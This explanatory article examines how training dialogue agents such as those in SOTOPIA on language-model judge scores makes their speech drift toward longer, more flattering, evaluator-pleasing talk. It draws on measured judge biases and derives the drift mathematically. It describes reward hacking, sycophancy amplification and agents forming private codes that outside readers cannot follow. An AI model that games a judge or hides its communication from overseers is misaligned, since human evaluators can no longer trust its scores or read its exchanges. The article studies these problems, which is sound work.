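# How language-model judges change the way agents talk: drift toward evaluator-pleasing style in dialogue training

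## What is rewarded when a language model judges a conversation between agents?

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model writes what a character or an assistant says and does. To teach these agents to bargain, persuade, console and cooperate, researchers often let two of them talk, have another language model judge the conversation, and train the speaking model to produce more of the talk that scores well. The judge's scores stand in for human ratings, which would be slow and expensive to collect. If the judge overvalues something, such as length, courtesy or reassurance, the agents' speech can drift toward it while remaining ordinary, readable English.

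The *policy* is the language model being trained, which produces an agent's utterances. The *partner* is the other agent in the conversation, either a fixed model or a copy of the policy. The *judge* is the language model that scores the conversation, using a written list of criteria called the *rubric*. The score is called the *judge reward* when the policy is trained to increase it.

### One episode in SOTOPIA

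Much of the research on conversing agents uses SOTOPIA, a text environment for social role-play. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it by having GPT-4 draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters with jobs, personalities and secrets, then correcting the drafts by hand. Each task places two characters in one scenario and gives each a goal hidden from the other. How much of each other's profile they see depends on their relationship, ranging from everything but the secrets for friends to nothing for strangers.

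Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which two friends are camping on a cold night. William wants to keep the only blanket for himself, and Mia wants him to share it. She asks for the blanket, and he answers that he is cold too and needs it more. She then proposes sharing it, but he is not comfortable lying that close to her. She puts on more clothes and moves away, and the episode ends.

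The characters take turns, and on each turn a character can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. An episode ends when a character leaves or after 20 turns, which Zhou and colleagues found to be enough for people to finish most tasks. GPT-4 then reads the conversation and gives each character a written rationale and a whole-number score on each of seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
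|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress toward the character's private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behavior that fits the character's profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | A better or worse tie with the other character, or a change in reputation |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or prospects gained or lost |
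| Secret | −10 to 0 | Leaks of what the character wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |

In the blanket episode, the verdict that Mia missed her goal and that the friendship seems worse for it translates to a low goal score and a relationship score below zero. The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, so even a flawless conversation earns only 40/7, or about 5.7, and an overall score between 3 and 4 is more than half the maximum.

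Very little in the rubric concerns how a character talks. For believability, the judge is told to check whether the agent repeats the other's words for no reason and whether it is "overly polite" for the context. None of the seven scales mentions length. The goal scale gives credit for progress, so a character who visibly tries can score points without succeeding.

### Why use a judge at all

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sotopia-RL* that persuasion and collaboration have no such check. The link between a good line and a good outcome is also loose. A misleading claim may win a negotiation, whereas a wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the result. If Mia had got the blanket by frightening William with talk of hypothermia, her goal score would have gone up, but people could still disagree about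 whether the conversation was good.

People can supply that opinion, but slowly. The human raters in the SOTOPIA study needed 10 to 15 minutes per episode. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent in the same environment using about 3,200 conversations, which would take one rater more than 500 hours to judge.

The alternative is to pick social situations with a definite outcome. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) assembles 22 games of bargaining, bluffing and hidden roles in which the rules decide who wins. The paper describes language-model judges as costly, subjective and noisy, with known biases toward longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. Yet a judge using SOTOPIA's scoring on the same games agreed with the result in 92.5% of comparisons between two players. This is good evidence that a judge can follow a conversation, but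 weaker evidence that it can assess comfort or compromise, because a game's transcript usually shows who won, while nothing in the blanket episode shows whether William was kind enough.

### How a score changes the model

*Behavior cloning* trains a model to imitate recorded conversations, usually those of a stronger model. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents play 100 newly generated tasks, with ten pairs of characters for each task. They kept the conversations in which GPT-4 rated goal completion highly and trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to reproduce the turns. They also had two copies of the small model talk to each other, used GPT-4 to rate how far each character had come toward its goal, and made the highly rated conversations the next training set. They filtered only on goal completion because GPT-4's ratings had agreed best with human ratings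 on that dimension. In the behavior cloning step, GPT-4 wrote the examples, selected them and then helped to evaluate the result, so any preference it has affects all three stages.

Reinforcement learning also uses the bad conversations. The policy produces utterances, a judge (or a smaller model trained to predict the judge's scores) scores them, and the update makes utterances more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. The two usual algorithms compute the expected score differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward from the conversation so far. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average, so that answer *i* has the advantage A<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub>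 − R̄, usually divided by the spread of the group's scores. Both algorithms limit how much one update can change the policy. Training often also includes a *KL penalty*, β · KL(policy ‖ reference), which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. KL measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible texts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the reference is typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A smaller β lets the agent's language move further from that starting point to raise its score.

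An agent's score also depends on its conversation partner. In *self-play*, copies of one model play all the roles, so a policy that scores well may have learned only to suit its own copy. This is a reason to test it with an unfamiliar partner as well. *SAVOIR* (2026) reports results both in self-play and with GPT-4o as the partner.

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 score each participant on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions at the end of the conversation, and used the total as that participant's reward. Because this reward covers the whole conversation, a poor turn earns credit whenever the conversation ends well. They therefore also had GPT-5 check that every utterance was natural, included some reasoning, followed the proper format and showed no signs of degeneration, and they set the reward to zero for any turn that failed.

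Yu and colleagues instead scored each utterance. With the finished dialogue in view, GPT-4o estimated how much each line had contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the line's reward was that fraction of the final score:

r<sub>t</sub> = G · A(a<sub>t</sub>, τ)

G is the score for the episode, a<sub>t</sub> is the utterance at turn t, and τ is the whole conversation. If Mia had scored 9 for her goal and the judge had credited her second line with 0.5, the reward for that line would have been 4.5. Yu and colleagues calculated these rewards for goal, relationship and knowledge, rescaled and averaged the three, and trained a reward model to predict the outcome from the dialogue up to that point. They then used the reward model to train the policy.

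*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines scores for each utterance with a score for the outcome. After every utterance, its reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including goal advancement and "relational attunement", and the share of criteria passed is the utterance's score. These scores have a weight of 0.3, and the last turn also receives an outcome score with a weight of 1. The choice of scoring matters for style because a courteous phrase can raise the reward at every turn when each utterance is scored, but under a single final score it does so only if it improves the judge's impression of the whole conversation.

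### How well GPT-4 matched human raters

Before anyone trained against the SOTOPIA judge, Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings. They sampled about 200 episodes (222 according to their appendix, including 42 in which a human played at least one part) and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of 235 workers, 43 passed the qualification, and two of these rated each episode.

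The raters agreed moderately with each other. Randolph's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement, averaged 0.503 across seven very different dimensions after the researchers merged the 11-point scales into five bands. That corresponds to two raters choosing the same band about 60% of the time. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no linear relation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores, and 1 means a perfect one.

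| Dimension | Agreement among humans (kappa) | GPT-4 and humans, when models played the characters (correlation) | GPT-4 and humans, when people played them (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
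| Social rules | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secret | 0.95 | 0.22 | not reported |

As a judge, GPT-4 did well on goals, fairly well on money and relationships, and badly on secrets, social rules and knowledge. Human raters agreed almost perfectly on secrets, but this is less impressive than it looks because leaks were rare and most raters had nothing to mark down. The average human score there was within half a point of zero for every model. The raters barely agreed with one another on believability and relationship, the dimensions closest to how somebody talks, so there was hardly a shared human standard for a judge to match.

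When GPT-4's scores differed from people's, they were more often too high than too low, and on secrets and social rules they were often well above the whole range of human scores. GPT-4 also seems to have scored believability too high. On average, it gave agents running on Llama-2, an open model from Meta, 8.10 out of 10, while human raters gave them 4.28. For agents running on GPT-4 itself, the averages were 9.28 and 7.63. These differences are large but rough, because the two sets of averages cover different samples of conversations. When Zhou and colleagues gave the judge a finer description of each part of the scale, its correlation with human scores stayed at 0.71 on goals and fell from 0.33 to −0.59 on social rules.

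The judge may not be solely at fault for wordy dialogue, since human raters using the same rubric did not penalize it either. In a set of hard scenarios, people playing a character averaged 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4 averaged 45.5 and often restated what the other speaker had said before answering. The judge rated the two about equally believable. So did the human raters, who gave GPT-4 8.48 and people 8.43 or 8.53, depending on the partner.

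All these figures describe conversations that nobody had yet optimized for GPT-4's approval. A correlation of 0.71 measures how well the judge ranks ordinary conversations, but training favors unusual ones that score high for whatever reason. *SOTOPIA-π* found that the *judge–human gap*, the difference between the judge's score and human raters' score for the same conversations, widened with training.

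### Reward hacking and two kinds of drift

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Yu and colleagues suspect it when an improvement appears only with one partner or one evaluator, or disappears when humans rate the result. Swapping in other evaluator models is easy, but it can't reveal a preference that all the models share, whereas human ratings can.

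*Judge-driven drift* is a change in an agent's language toward features that the judge overvalues. For example, an invented character named Mia, asking William for the blanket in a freezing tent, might eventually say, "I completely hear you, William, and I so appreciate your honesty; could we explore an option that honors both our needs?" Her request is understandable, but few people would talk that way in that situation.

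*Co-adaptive drift* is a change in language that arises because speaker and listener train together and need only understand each other. An invented example is "Blanket blanket, moon two", which William, if he had trained alongside Mia, would take as an offer to swap at two in the morning. A *private code* is a use of words that the trained agents understand but an outside reader does not. It can arise without a judge, as long as the two agents are rewarded for coordinating.

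## Why does training on a judge's score change an agent's style?

An agent's style drifts when the judge overvalues some surface feature of talk and training pushes the agent toward whatever raises the score. Both causes are necessary, because a biased judge that only grades conversations doesn't change them, and training against an accurate judge would improve them. Researchers have measured the bias in many judges without training anything against them, mostly on single answers to questions and less often on dialogue. How training enlarges that bias can largely be worked out with algebra.

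### Measured biases in judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the effect of length in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that five items became ten and every point was made twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2 (8.7%). The sample is tiny and all three judges are long out of date, but the design is clean because the two answers differ only in padding.

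A judge that doesn't reward a repeated list can still favor longer answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for rival answers before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, with instructions to use 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters' Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses as in chess, rose with the word count. Length may help even with a judge that doesn't reward repetition because a longer argument usually contains at least something new.

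Other features need a more careful comparison, because a flattering answer may also be longer or vaguer than a neutral one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness, one at a time. A second rewrite removed the exaggerated feature, and they compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They showed the pairs to three general-purpose language models acting as judges and to four reward models, which are networks trained on people's choices to score answers. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair.

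The judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges' choices also differed widely from people's on length and vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, averaged over the five features, but they did not favor flattery more than people did. They strongly favored lists, but so did people, so this hardly counts as a bias. The test covered single answers to single questions, and Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that flattery may work differently over several turns.

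The human choices used to train the reward models showed only a slight preference for jargon. When only one of two answers used it, people picked that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models nevertheless disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Training them had apparently turned a slight preference in the data into a rule of thumb, so some amplification happens before anyone trains an agent.

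The length bias varies a great deal between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was a version of the other about 2.8 times as long, with no difference that should matter. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so an unbiased judge scores 0. A similar test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bullet points.

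| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When the shorter answer was a truncated one, all five models preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were not simply ignoring length. The markdown column shows a larger effect. Two human annotators preferred markdown in 57% of a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the judges preferred it in 73 to 97%, which confirmed that the effect reflects bias. This bias matters less for agents in a social scene, because people don't use bullet points in conversation with friends.

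*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every judge tested under a single pairwise rubric. That figure and Soumik's may not be on the same scale, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges always favor longer responses. The bias more likely depends on the model, the wording of the rubric and how the extra words were added.

*The Unreliable Judges* compared six language models with 71 human experts as graders of free-text answers. Unlike the experts' scores, the models' scores rose with length and variety of vocabulary. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions, long answers kept their high scores even though they no longer answered the question, while short answers lost theirs. The models' preference for length is therefore hard to explain as a reward for thoroughness.

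Some of the advantage of longer responses comes from the rubric and would remain even if the judge applied it perfectly. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a longer response has more opportunities to satisfy a list of criteria. A checklist that gives points for what a response includes, without deducting any for superfluous material, will always favor the speaker who covers everything. The yes-or-no criteria that SocialRL generates for each utterance seem to share this property.

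### Biases in judging dialogue

In the most recent measurement on dialogue, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 down to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each play the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. All eight then ranked the eight conversations for each case without knowing which model had played the doctor. Doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.66 places better when the judges saw only the first two turns, and 2.7 to 3 places better when they saw four turns or more. For single answers to written questions, the figure was 1.31 places.

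In these comparisons, length still correlates with higher rank among 2026 judges, and the association was, if anything, stronger in conversation. The comparisons hold the case, the judge and the doctor model constant, but the study did not vary length experimentally, so doctors who write more may rank higher because they ask better questions. Physicians had not finished their blinded review, so no human ranking was available to control for quality.

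Ansari and colleagues mainly tested whether judges favor their own output, and found that they do. A judge ranked its own single answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and its own conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher. Showing the writers' names slightly weakened the effect on single answers, so knowing which answers are its own is a poor explanation for a judge's preference. More likely, the judge favors a familiar way of writing. If so, training on its score would tend to move an agent toward the judge's own style.

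People like long replies too, so a judge overvalues length only if it favors long replies more than people do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken multi-turn dialogue, human listeners preferred the longer of two replies more often than the shorter, by 12.9 percentage points. The gap was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini therefore favored length much less than people did, and the other two judges exceeded people by margins within the statistical error, although *MTalk-Bench* presents the results as a systematic overvaluation of length by language models.

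Very short replies are a clearer case. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 40 interview excerpts chosen because language-model judges and people disagreed most about them. In ten, the interviewee gave a reply like "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really," which the judge usually scored lower than people did. Because of how the excerpts were chosen, ten in 40 doesn't estimate how often this happens. But ordinary conversation depends on small confirmations like these, and an agent that loses points for them will learn to speak in full sentences.

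The evidence on courtesy and warmth is mixed. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists sentiment bias, in which a judge mistakes polite or emotional wording for quality, among the known faults of judges. *HEART* (2026), which tests emotional-support dialogue, found that leading models agreed with human evaluators in about 78.7% of comparisons. It concluded that models achieve this agreement through warmth and fluency of style, whereas people draw on a wider range of strategies and on the context.

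*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports more favorable results for the judge. Across 150 conversations, the ranking from a language model's comparisons correlated at 0.85 with the ranking from people's choices. But when two conversations differed by only one point on the judge's scale, people chose the higher-scored one 51% of the time, which is about chance. In *MTalk-Bench*, too, the judges agreed well with people when one system was far better, but much less when the two were close.

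GRPO compares utterances from one policy in one situation, so they will often be about equally good. A judge that is excellent at telling a kind conversation from a callous one may be little help in choosing between two adequate lines, and a bias toward length or reassurance can then decide which scores higher. The usual division by the spread of the group's scores makes this worse. If eight utterances differ only in length and their scores lie within a few hundredths of a point, the division makes those hundredths count as much as a real difference in quality.

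### How optimization enlarges a bias

Suppose that training maximizes the average judge reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E<sub>π</sub>[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>)

Here y is an utterance, r(y) is its reward, π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, π is the policy, and everything depends on the conversation so far. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π\*(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

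The constant Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an utterance is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). To see why, insert this formula into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Researchers call this reweighting exponential tilting.

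Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the tilting does to any trait g of an utterance, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β here.) The average of the trait changes by

Cov<sub>0</sub>(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over utterances from the starting model. When the optimization is weak this is approximately Cov<sub>0</sub>(g, r)/β. The trait increases if, in the starting model's own talk, utterances that have more of it tend to score higher. The designers need not have intended this, and nothing requires the judge to mention the trait in its rationale.

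Length gives an exact result. Let the number of words L follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the reward rise by a for each extra word. Tilting multiplies the bell curve by exp(aL/β), and completing the square in the exponent gives

−(L − μ)²/2σ² + aL/β = −(L − μ − aσ²/β)²/2σ² + constant

This is the same bell curve in another place. Mean length shifts by aσ²/β, and the spread stays as it was.

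In an invented example, an agent's utterances average 40 words with a standard deviation of 12, the judge adds 0.01 points per word, and β is 0.05. The average shifts by 0.01 × 144 / 0.05 = 28.8 words. This small bonus per word therefore raises the trained agent's average to 68.8 words, an increase of 72%.

Suppose the judge also rewards some quality that varies independently of length, and that one standard deviation of it raises the score by 0.05. The formula gives a shift in quality of 0.05/0.05, or one standard deviation. One standard deviation of length raises the score by 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, so length shifts by 0.12/0.05 = 2.4 standard deviations. The agent has really improved, but its length has changed more than twice as much as its quality. The average reward rises by 0.338, with 0.288 (85%) coming from length and 0.05 from quality. Someone who saw only the average reward on a training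 chart would have little reason to suspect that most of the gain came from longer utterances.

The ratio of 2.4 to 1 doesn't depend on β. A penalty ten times as strong would reduce the added length to 2.9 words and the gain in quality to a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL penalty therefore controls how much the policy changes, but doesn't shift the balance of that change from style toward substance.

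The shift also depends on the square of σ, which is a property of the agent, not the judge. If σ had been 6 words instead of 12, training with the same judge would have lengthened the agent's utterances by 7.2 words instead of 28.8. Training most easily changes features that already vary in the starting model's output. A language model can say the same thing at many lengths and with more or less courtesy, but few or none of its attempts may include a line that actually persuades William to give up the blanket.

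If a stock phrase adds the same amount to the reward wherever it appears, training multiplies the odds of its use by a constant factor. If 20% of an agent's replies open with "I completely understand," and the opening adds 0.05 to the reward, then at β = 0.05 the odds multiply by e, about 2.72, and the share rises to 40%. At β = 0.025, it rises to 65%. A phrase that the starting model never uses remains unused, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. This may also explain why the agent's replies stay readable. At β = 0.05, a string of gibberish that the starting model would produce once in a billion attempts would need a bonus of about 1.04 to become common, which is more than a judge that scores from 0 to 1 can give.

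The effect can occur without reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N candidates and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. With the invented judge above and N = 8, the chosen utterances would be about 16 words longer than average and 0.55 standard deviations better, again in the ratio of 2.4 to 1. Training on conversations that a judge rated highly, as SOTOPIA-π did, is a similar kind of selection.

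### Where the calculation could mislead

The formula describes the end point of an ideal optimization. Real runs stop early, and PPO and GRPO limit each step, so the actual shift at a given β is usually smaller. The calculation also treats quality and length as independent. If better utterances need more words, part of the agent's extra length is justified. Utterance lengths also aren't normally distributed, since none is shorter than zero and a few are very long. This long tail would make the shift larger.

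The example's least safe assumption is that each extra word adds the same reward. Fewer than one in a hundred of the agent's original utterances were as long as its average utterance after training, so a study of the judge on ordinary text would have included almost nothing that long. The reward for extra words may level off at 60 words or turn into a penalty at 100, in which case the drift stops there, but it may also increase.

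Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimization can even reverse the direction of drift. The exponential then gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring utterances, so a few rare ones with extreme scores can outweigh the average tendency. Training on a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter answer in Soumik's test, could in principle still make an agent's utterances longer if the very highest scores went to long ones. Shapira and colleagues tested agreement with users' false beliefs experimentally, and they report that reward gaps for this trait are common and that these gaps caused drift in every configuration they tried.

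### Why conversation makes the problem worse

A judge often gives a ten-turn conversation one score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, note that a single verdict on a long output gives equal credit to all its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. They studied single speakers answering medical and scientific questions, but a final score for a dialogue spreads credit in the same way. Mia might open with an empty compliment, then propose that William take the blanket until two and she take it afterward. If he agrees, the compliment gets as much credit as the proposal.

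Blurred credit by itself produces noise, not drift. Empty compliments also occur in conversations that fail, so if they don't affect the score, the credit and blame cancel out over enough samples. But they cancel slowly, and some habits do affect the score slightly. Such a habit can appear in every turn of every scenario, so every conversation can provide evidence about it. The two o'clock proposal is useful at one moment in one scenario, and the evidence for it comes only from the few conversations in which the agent happened to try it. When credit is blurred, a common habit with a weak effect on the score can therefore be easier to learn than a rare action with a strong effect. This argument is based on how the algorithms work, and none of the studies above tested it on conversing agents.

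Zhang and colleagues improved results by dividing the judge's score among the tokens according to how much each had influenced the verdict, which they computed from the judge's gradients. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way scored 68.9 on research questions, compared with 65.9 when the whole answer received one score. But this method rewards whatever influenced the judge, so if warm phrasing produced the favorable verdict, training reinforces the warm phrasing more precisely than a single score would.

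Courtesy is also low-risk under many rubrics. On SOTOPIA's scales for secrets and social rules, a character can only lose points, and a polite sentence that commits to nothing loses none. It may also gain points on the relationship scale. The only instruction that counts against courtesy, a check for excessive politeness, is part of the believability scale, which GPT-4 scored generously. A blunt refusal or a joke could do better in some scenes and much worse in others, so an agent that doesn't know which scene it is in maximizes its average score by staying pleasant. This conclusion also comes from reading the rubric, and a direct count of how often judges penalize polite turns would be better evidence.

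A different scoring rule changes the incentive. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, the judge scores a conversation by its worst turn, and later hedges don't raise the score. The rubric also penalizes replies that could have been written without the user present. The agent therefore can't offset a fault with pleasant filler, and generic sympathy counts as a fault. But the rule helps only because the rubric names the right faults. If the judge treated the rudest turn as the worst, the agent would have even more reason to be bland.

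Finally, the judge also reads the partner's words. Ansari and colleagues told their judges to score only the doctor and to treat the patient's replies as context. But in SOTOPIA, whether Mia reaches her goal and whether the friendship improves depend largely on what William says. Language models tend to match the warmth and length of their partner's messages. If Mia's thanks lead William to thank her back, their relationship looks better in the transcript, and her policy gets credit for William's sentences.

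The length formula can include the partner's response. Suppose the partner adds half a word for each extra word of Mia's (a guess for illustration), and the judge credits her with both at 0.01 per word. Each of her extra words then adds 0.015 to her score, and the invented shift of 28.8 words becomes 43.2. In self-play, each update makes both speakers wordier and warmer, and each new turn continues a transcript already in that style. With a fixed partner, only one side learns, which limits the feedback, although William's replies can still raise Mia's score for the tone that prompted them.

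## What changed in agents' talk when social simulations were trained on judge scores?

Three studies from 2024 to 2026 trained small language models in SOTOPIA on scores from a GPT judge. The judge's scores rose more than human ratings did in the two studies that collected both. The trained agent's utterances doubled in length in the only study that counted words. None of the three was designed to measure drift, so much of the evidence comes from tables in their appendices.

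### Imitating the conversations GPT-4 rated highest

*SOTOPIA-π*, the earliest of the three, trained Mistral-7B on highly rated conversations, first GPT-4's and then Mistral's own. For each character in each task, the study kept the two best-scoring GPT-4 conversations, plus any others in which both characters scored above a threshold. It kept the top fifth of Mistral's own conversations. Both models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because people and GPT-4 rated the same conversations at every stage of training.

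An example of the training format shows the kind of talk the model learned to imitate. Samuel has invited a friend on a weekend trip, and she has declined because of other commitments. The target reply opens with "I totally understand!" and uses another 65 words to promise shared costs, games, fun and no regrets. An agent can therefore learn long, reassuring turns through imitation, before a judge compares different wordings.

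The researchers tested each model by having it talk with GPT-3.5 in 14 hard scenarios, with two pairs of characters in each. Two people rated each of the 28 conversations. When the two raters disagreed badly, for example by more than five points on the 0 to 10 scale for goal completion, the researchers discarded the ratings and collected new ones. This happened with about a fifth of the conversations. The table gives the goal completion scores.

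| Model | GPT-4's score | Human score | Judge–human gap | Correlation between GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| After imitating itself only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| After behavior cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| After behavior cloning, then imitating itself | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

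GPT-4 rated the fully trained model almost as high as GPT-4 itself, at 5.71 against 5.89, while people rated it about a point lower than GPT-4, at 4.29 against 5.25. Training raised the model's human score by 1.40 points and its score from GPT-4 by 2.46, so the gap between the two scores grew from 0.36 to 1.42. GPT-4 also became worse at telling better conversations from worse ones. The correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.76 to 0.58, which means its scores accounted for 34% of the variation in human scores, down from 58%.

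The gap grew most on goal completion, the scale used to choose which conversations the model would imitate, and this is where reward hacking should show up. Averaged over all seven dimensions, the gap hardly changed (0.84 before training and 0.85 after), so GPT-4 had not simply become more generous on every dimension. On believability, which was not used in the filtering, the gap shrank from 3.00 to 1.91.

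The near-tie between the trained model and GPT-4 came from only 28 conversations and was partly luck. When GPT-4 rated a larger set of 140 hard conversations, the trained model scored 5.34 and GPT-4 scored 5.92. The trained model's one-point deficit in human scores isn't statistically significant (p = 0.21). That test implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is useful for judging other human comparisons of this size.

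The study did not count words or stock phrases, but after behavior cloning alone, the model had apparently learned to sound like GPT-4 without learning to get as much done. People rated it about as believable as GPT-4 (7.46 versus 7.54) but much less successful at reaching its goals (3.55 versus 5.25). The judge marked it down for its weaker goal performance less than people did. The fully trained model also made more suggestions than GPT-4, its teacher, in a scenario where one character tries to talk another out of hurting somebody. Over nine conversations per model, the researchers counted an average of 0.2 alternative solutions from untrained Mistral, 1.2 from GPT-4 and 2.9 from the fully trained model.

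The partner scored higher when it talked to the trained model. By human ratings, GPT-3.5's goal score rose from 2.98 opposite the untrained model to 5.55 opposite the trained one, higher than the trained model's own 4.29. Opposite GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored only 3.64. *SOTOPIA-π* infers that the two sides reached agreement more often. The scores fit that explanation, but they are also consistent with the trained model conceding easily.

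### How an agent's utterances doubled in length

In 2025, Yu and colleagues replaced the selection of whole conversations with about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate GPT-4o. To divide the credit among an agent's lines, GPT-4o rated each line's importance from 0 for no impact to 3 for a large one, and was instructed to ignore the line's quality. For goal completion, the instructions defined an effective line as one that led to a positive response from the other character. This already gives some credit for being agreeable, since partners tend to answer warmth with warmth.

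Before averaging the three reward dimensions, Yu and colleagues rescaled each dimension d so that the lowest-scoring line got 0 and the highest got 1:

r̃<sub>t,d</sub> = (r<sub>t,d</sub> − min<sub>k</sub> r<sub>k,d</sub>) / (max<sub>k</sub> r<sub>k,d</sub> − min<sub>k</sub> r<sub>k,d</sub>)

r<sub>t</sub> = (r̃<sub>t,goal</sub> + r̃<sub>t,relationship</sub> + r̃<sub>t,knowledge</sub>) / 3

If the minimum and maximum come from the same conversation, as the notation suggests, the conversation's score cancels out because every r in the fraction contains it as a factor. The reward would then reflect which lines mattered most, but not whether the conversation went well.

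The average favors lines that do several things at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mia's plain request for the blanket gets 1 for the goal and 0 for the other two dimensions, an average of 0.33. If she also sympathizes with William and asks how cold the night will get, the request may lose some force and get only 0.8 for the goal. But if the line gets 1 each for relationship and knowledge, it averages 0.93. The easiest way to do three things in one utterance is to make it longer. Yu and colleagues see the combination as a strength. In their case study, which also uses the blanket scenario, they praise Naomi, the friend who wants to share, for fitting empathy, information and the request into a single utterance.

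In the training step, the model writes 16 candidate replies to the same unfinished conversation, and the reward model scores each one before the partner responds. The reward is therefore a prediction of how useful a reply will be, based on its wording and the preceding conversation. The GPT-4o credit scores on which that prediction is based agreed reasonably well with human annotators' scores. On 20 conversations, they correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with the scores of four annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.93 with one another.

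The next table compares four versions of the model. GPT-4o gave all the scores except those in the human column. The secret-keeping scores cover all 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, and the other scores cover the 14 hard ones.

| Training | Words per utterance | Goal, by GPT-4o | Goal, by people | Believability | Secret-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 37.17 | 6.76 | not reported | 9.01 | −0.09 |
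| SOTOPIA-π method | 35.50 | 6.84 | 5.41 | 8.99 | −0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward only | 51.83 | 7.21 | 5.80 | 8.99 | −0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 76.53 | 7.81 | 5.89 | 9.01 | −0.61 |

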